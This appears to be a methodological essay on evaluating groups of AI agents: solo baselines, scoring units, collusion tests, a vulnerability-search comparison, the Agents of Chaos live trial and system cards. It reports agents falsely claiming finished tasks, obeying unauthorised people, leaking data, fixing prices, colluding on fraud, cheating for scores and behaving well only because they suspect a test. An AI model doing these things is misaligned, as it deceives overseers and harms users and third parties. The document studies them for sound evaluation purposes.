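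The coordination gap of 5 percentage points combines a 15-point loss from dividing the work with a 10-point gain from contact between the agents. Without the results from the separate agents, the gap could be mistaken for slight harm from contact. The company should keep the message board and look for a better way to divide the work.

If each of ten agents independently deletes files in 2% of runs, at least one will do so in about 18% of runs without any contact between them. The interaction effect is therefore the rise from 18% to 40%. A tester who had only the first and last columns would see a rise from 2% to 40% and overestimate the effect of interaction.

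Chance would seldom produce a difference that large between two sets of 50 runs, but it easily could with ten runs of each. Because agents in contact affect one another's results, the tester has to count each run of the whole group as one result. The tester also has to check that the separate agents were in fact separate, since OpenAI's test showed that this can't safely be assumed.

### What to score

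A group of agents needs at least three scores: how much of the work it finished, what harm it did to others, and how each agent behaved. Combining them into one score would hide cases like the takeovers in MAMUBench, where cancelling another user's jobs raised the value of the finished work.

Checking only the finished work misses much of the harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentLeak, a benchmark that tests whether groups of agents keep private information private. Checks of the final output alone missed 41.7% of the violations, because agents also leaked information in their messages, shared memory and requests to tools.

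The tester must also define the unit each score counts. The usual measure in security research is the attack success rate. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations, 13 of which calculate their own attack success rate. Suppose an attacker takes over one agent out of ten in every run. The attack succeeds in 100% of runs but against only 10% of agents, and a paper could report either number as the attack success rate. Yang and colleagues recommend stating the unit in the name, as in "per-run" or "per-agent" success.

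Scoring each agent's conduct is harder because the agent that does the damage may be acting on what another agent told it. Suppose one agent posts a wrong rule about old calendar files, a second copies the rule into the shared notes, and a third reads the notes and deletes the files. A full record shows the order of these events but not whether the post caused the deletion. To find out, the tester can restart the run from just before the post, leave the post out, and see whether the third agent still deletes the files. This would take several reruns, because agents don't always act the same way twice. Of the 20 evaluations in the audit that kept full records, only one also mapped which events depended on which.

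### Changing one condition at a time

After the basic comparison, the tester can vary the group's size, mix of models, shared resources and instructions, each of which helps explain a different kind of result. For example, changing the models could show whether the job queue flooded because of the incentive or because the agents were identical. In the clinic, changing the instructions showed that much of Opus 5's coordination gap came from unclear priorities.

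A tester who varies group size can hold either the total budget or the budget per agent constant, but not both. Anthropic gave every group in its game experiment 12 hours, so a group of 80 agents had eight times as many agent-hours as a group of ten. Fixing the total is better for a company that wants to spend its money well, while fixing the amount per agent is better for one that wants to know what happens as more users send their own agents.

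Yang and colleagues advise testers to change one factor while keeping the definition of failure the same, and to record the model, settings, environment state and grader version for each run. Many evaluations fall short of this. Only 18 of the 44 in the audit report exactly how many agents took part.

Changing one factor at a time misses effects that appear only when two factors change together. For example, a large group might fail with shared files even though a large group with separate files and a small group with shared files both work well. A tester who suspects such an effect needs to test that combination separately.

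### Collusion needs a different comparison

Collusion requires at least two agents, so a solo baseline is no use for measuring it. Instead, the tester has to keep the agents in a group and vary the relationship between them.

Blocking private messages in a pricing game may not stop sellers from coordinating. Suppose three sellers each pay $10 for a product, and competition should push the price close to that. They charge $16 when they can exchange private messages and $15 when they can't. The messages seem to add only $1, but even without them customers pay about $5 more than they would under competition. The sellers may be matching one another's prices through a public price list, as Anthropic's agents did. A better test would also hide or delay the list, and compare every result with the competitive price.

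Some existing tests work this way. Yang and colleagues mention MESA, which removes or masks the links between agents, and CalBench, which changes the coordination rules while keeping each agent's private information the same. Li and colleagues report that agents in MultiAgentFraudBench attempted financial fraud on simulated social platforms with and without collusion, and that collusion roughly doubled the fraud's success.

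Collusion can also be hard to see in what the agents write. Li and colleagues report that having a model read the transcripts was not enough to catch it in Colosseum, a benchmark where agents share out things like hospital resources and tickets. The researchers also needed a measure based on regret, the difference between the result a choice produced and the best result available. Regret shows when an agent's decisions keep favouring its partner, even if the agent explains each one politely and its messages give no sign of collusion.

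### The search that found 266 flaws

Leaving out a comparison can make interaction seem to add much more than it does. In Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, 45 agents in contact with each other found more than twelve times as many flaws as agents working separately, but most of that gain disappears under more equal conditions.

| Mythos Preview's finds | Separate agents | Agents in contact | Ratio |
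|---|---|---|---|
| Totals as published | 21 | 266 | 12.7 |
| After 6.5 million tokens | 21 | about 64 | 3.0 |
| After 6.5 million tokens, core directories only | 21 | about 32 | 1.5 |

The second row adjusts for the difference in token use. The agents in contact used 27 million tokens and found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so they would have found about 64 flaws after 6.5 million tokens, the total the separate agents used. The last row also excludes the half of those flaws that lay outside the core directories, because the separate agents had not been sent there. The remaining difference, 32 to 21, is small enough to be luck, which fits Anthropic's view that the cost per flaw was comparable in the core directories.

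This last adjustment may be unfair to the group, because it counts all the tokens the group spent but only half of what it found. If half of those tokens also went to code outside the core directories, the group used about a third as many tokens per core find as the separate agents did, rather than two thirds. The published totals don't break down token use by directory, so the true ratio could be anywhere between the two.

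The larger search also found 12 of the separate agents' 21 flaws, more than half, so adding the separate agents to it would have gained nine flaws. Anthropic nonetheless calls the methods largely complementary, since they had only 12 finds in common.

Anthropic's comparison lacks a group of 45 agents with the same freedom to search anywhere, the same 27 million tokens and no forum. If such a group had found 200 different flaws, contact between agents would account for 66 of the 266. The group might well have found far fewer, since copies of a model tend to make the same choices and could have used many of their tokens on the same flaws. The forum's main benefit may be avoiding duplicates or sharing the tools the agents built. A single agent with 27 million tokens would also have been a useful baseline.

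The gain also depends on the model. A group running on Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws in the same experiment.

Finding flaws is easy to divide among agents, because one agent can miss a flaw without spoiling another's work. Anderson accepts that the two methods did about equally well after accounting for token use, but expects contact between agents to help more in real attacks, where many agents can act before the defenders respond and an agent that finds one weakness can tell another where to look for the next. This is plausible, and the July incident gives it some support, but the vulnerability search didn't test it.

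### How often testers make the comparison

Matched comparisons are rare in security research. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, 21 studied a failure that could also happen to a single agent, but only six of those tested one for comparison. The other 15 showed that an attack works on a group, but not whether the group made it worse.

Of the 36 evaluations that studied a failure with no meaningful single-agent version, another 12 varied the relation between agents. The totals overlap because some evaluations studied both kinds of failure. Of the 44 evaluations, 39 tested at least two conditions, but they often compared one attack or defence with another. Such comparisons are useful for choosing a defence but can't show what interaction adds.

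The audit covers only security. Research on teamwork does somewhat better, and both CooperBench and MAMUBench have solo baselines.

Li and colleagues found the same narrowness in a broader survey of safety benchmarks published up to March 2026. Nine of the 40 benchmarks they catalogued test groups of agents. All nine confine the agents to an isolated environment with a limited set of tools, so none tests how errors spread from agent to agent in a live system.

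Six of the nine measure only safety, not whether the group did anything useful. A group that refused every request would get a perfect score, so a better score might just mean that the agents had stopped doing their tasks. Two of the other three combine safety and usefulness in a single score.

One of the nine, SafeAgents, does include a matched comparison. It tested the same harmful prompts on single agents and on groups with a central coordinator. On one set of prompts, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a group. The single agent was already vulnerable, and the group arrangement raised the success rate by about 21 percentage points. Testing only single agents would have understated the danger, while a reader who saw only the group result might have blamed the group arrangement for all of it.

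### What a live trial can find

A controlled test can measure only the failures its designer thought to look for. A live trial can reveal others, because it gives agents real tools, lets people use the agents freely, and records what goes wrong.

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran a two-week test, reported in *Agents of Chaos*, in which twenty AI researchers used six agents and tried to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that can keep an agent running around the clock. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and a memory that lasted between conversations, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. The agents could also send email and talk to people and other agents on the chat service Discord.

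The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches and describe eleven cases in detail. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, revealed private information and used computing resources without limit. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. A grader therefore has good reason to check the files rather than rely on the agent's account.

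In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret from its owner. Ash agreed, but then let slip that a secret existed, and the researcher told it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email account, asked twice for confirmation, and went ahead. It lost access to its mail, and nobody had properly checked that the secret was gone. A benchmark designer probably wouldn't have invented this chain of events. But it involved one agent and two people, so it isn't evidence about interaction between agents.

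Shapira and colleagues argue that one clear example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, whereas showing that a system is safe takes a great deal of evidence. This is a sound argument for their method, but they did not try to estimate how often agents fail, and their results can't be used to do so. The eleven cases could come from a system that fails every hour or from one that fails only when twenty experts spend two weeks attacking it.

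The conditions were also unusually loose, because the researchers deliberately gave untrusted people direct access to the agents, which OpenClaw's makers advise against. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents seldom used their ability to work unprompted, even when told to be independent. The trial is therefore better evidence about how agents behave among many people than about how they interact with one another on their own.

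It may be most useful as a source of ideas for controlled tests. A tester could take a case in which one agent taught another an unsafe practice, rebuild it in a sandbox, and run it 50 times with the chat channel open and 50 times with it closed. Comparing the two sets of runs would show whether the second agent learned the practice from the first or would have adopted it anyway.

Sandboxed tests may make agents look safer than they are. Li and colleagues found consistently higher rates of unsafe behaviour on more realistic benchmarks than on less realistic ones covering similar risks. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so realism may not explain the whole gap.

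### What developers' system cards test

Developers have tested groups of agents for some time, but mostly to measure how much more work they can do. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a multi-agent search test in which Opus directed other Claude models, according to the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (dave-engineer, 2025).

The Opus 4.6 system card compares a single agent with a multi-agent arrangement on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Anthropic reports that the single agent scored 83.73% and the multi-agent arrangement scored 86.57%, a gain of 2.8 points.

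Even here, Anthropic treated the two sides slightly differently. When it later searched for answers that agents had reached in unintended ways, such as by finding leaked solutions, it found three more from the single agent and marked them all wrong. It found 11 from the multi-agent arrangement, but it reran those questions with the leaks blocked, and eight of the new answers were right. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the gain would have been about 2.2 points, which is a small difference but matters because the gain itself is small.

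Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has a longer multi-agent section under capabilities, with a search test, a programming test and a comparison of harnesses. The alignment assessment covers matters such as honesty, misleading users and cooperation with misuse, but none of its headings are about groups. Some of its scenarios may involve several agents, though the card has no separate result for how Opus 5 treats other agents.

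Vending-Bench Arena comes closer to testing conduct, because it shows whether competing agents lie to one another or fix prices. Developers publish little about how their models behave in groups, as opposed to how much a group can achieve, as Anderson pointed out in late August 2026. He also wrote that the Arena and the Opus 5 tests were the only multi-agent evaluations in any system card, but this overlooks the search tests for Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

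Developers have since published more cards, some of them very long. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's safety report for that model has 217 pages. The main points he draws from it concern the model by itself, such as its resistance to planted instructions and its awareness of being tested. They don't include a test of groups of agents, though Google may have run one.

### Cost

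The invented calendar test already takes a lot of compute. Suppose the tester tries three more group sizes and two alternatives each for the mix of models, the shared resources and the instructions. Changing one factor at a time gives ten settings, including the original. With 50 runs where the agents are in contact and 50 where they are not for each setting, the tester needs 1,000 runs and 20 billion tokens. Testing every combination would take 108 settings and 216 billion tokens.

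Small groups and short tasks are much cheaper to test. Anthropic ran its conflict experiment 120 times per model and its group votes 400 times, so a large developer can afford some such tests. A sensible tester would start with a few cheap runs in many settings and save the long runs for settings where something looks wrong.

These tests can still miss rare failures. If a harmful event never occurs in n runs, the tester can only be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. After 120 runs without the event, the rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Ruling out a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs would take about 3,000 runs without one. For failures this rare, a company has to rely on monitoring its agents in deployment.

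### Too many possible groups

There are too many possible groups of agents to test them all. With five models to choose from, there are 1,001 ways to make up a group of ten agents, even if their instructions and tools stay the same. Testing pairs would take only 15 combinations, but it can miss problems that appear only in larger groups. For example, two agents may be able to share a queue that ten would block.

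Testers can at least start with the groups people already use. A company knows which of its agents share a codebase, and it can compare that group with one or two extremes, such as copies of a single model and an even mix of models. This works less well where agents come and go. Group membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, so those evaluations are a poor guide to a public website that any user's agent can join.

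Results from one test may also not carry over to another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks, none of them multi-agent, and checked whether each benchmark ranked the models similarly. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. W was 0.10, no better than chance. Four benchmarks are too few to be conclusive, but if single-agent tests disagree this much, results from one multi-agent test can't be assumed to hold on others.

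### Unrealistic peers

Most experiments use copies of one model with nearly identical instructions. Anthropic expects real-world agents to behave less alike, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. Its findings about identical choices may therefore overstate the problem for a public market, though perhaps not for a company that runs thousands of copies of one model on the same code.

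Testers can make the peers more realistic by using models from several developers and giving each agent a history of earlier work. Yang and colleagues suggest also having different organisations manage the agents in a test, as would happen in practice.

Agents may also notice that the situation is artificial. Thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier Gemini models. In one case it decided against sabotage because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". An agent that behaves well for this reason might not behave well with real colleagues. Suspecting a test can also make behavior worse, as when Fable 5 fixed prices partly because it thought nobody real could be hurt. Comparing agents with and without contact only partly solves this problem. The difference between the results may still be informative if agents are equally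 suspicious in both conditions, but the presence of many unfamiliar agents could itself make them suspect a test.

### Results that date quickly

A measured result applies to the models tested, and developers replace those within months. By December 2026, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* was comparing GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, neither of which was available when Anthropic published its study of groups in August. The article describes tests by the security company Gray Swan in which models cheated to raise their scores at rates ranging from 0.8% to 62.8%. With differences this large, replacing one model in a group could change the result substantially.

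Testers can keep up with new models only if they can rerun old tests on them with little effort. Researchers have identified public code, data or other materials for 31 of the 44 evaluations in Yang and colleagues' audit, but the formats differ so much that a task or grader from one would need adapting to work in another. A developer could keep the tasks, harness and grader fixed in its own tests and run them before each release, as it already does with single-agent benchmarks.

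Some findings should still hold when newer models replace the ones tested. For example, the incentive to flood the job queue will still exist, but testers would have to measure again how many agents act on it.
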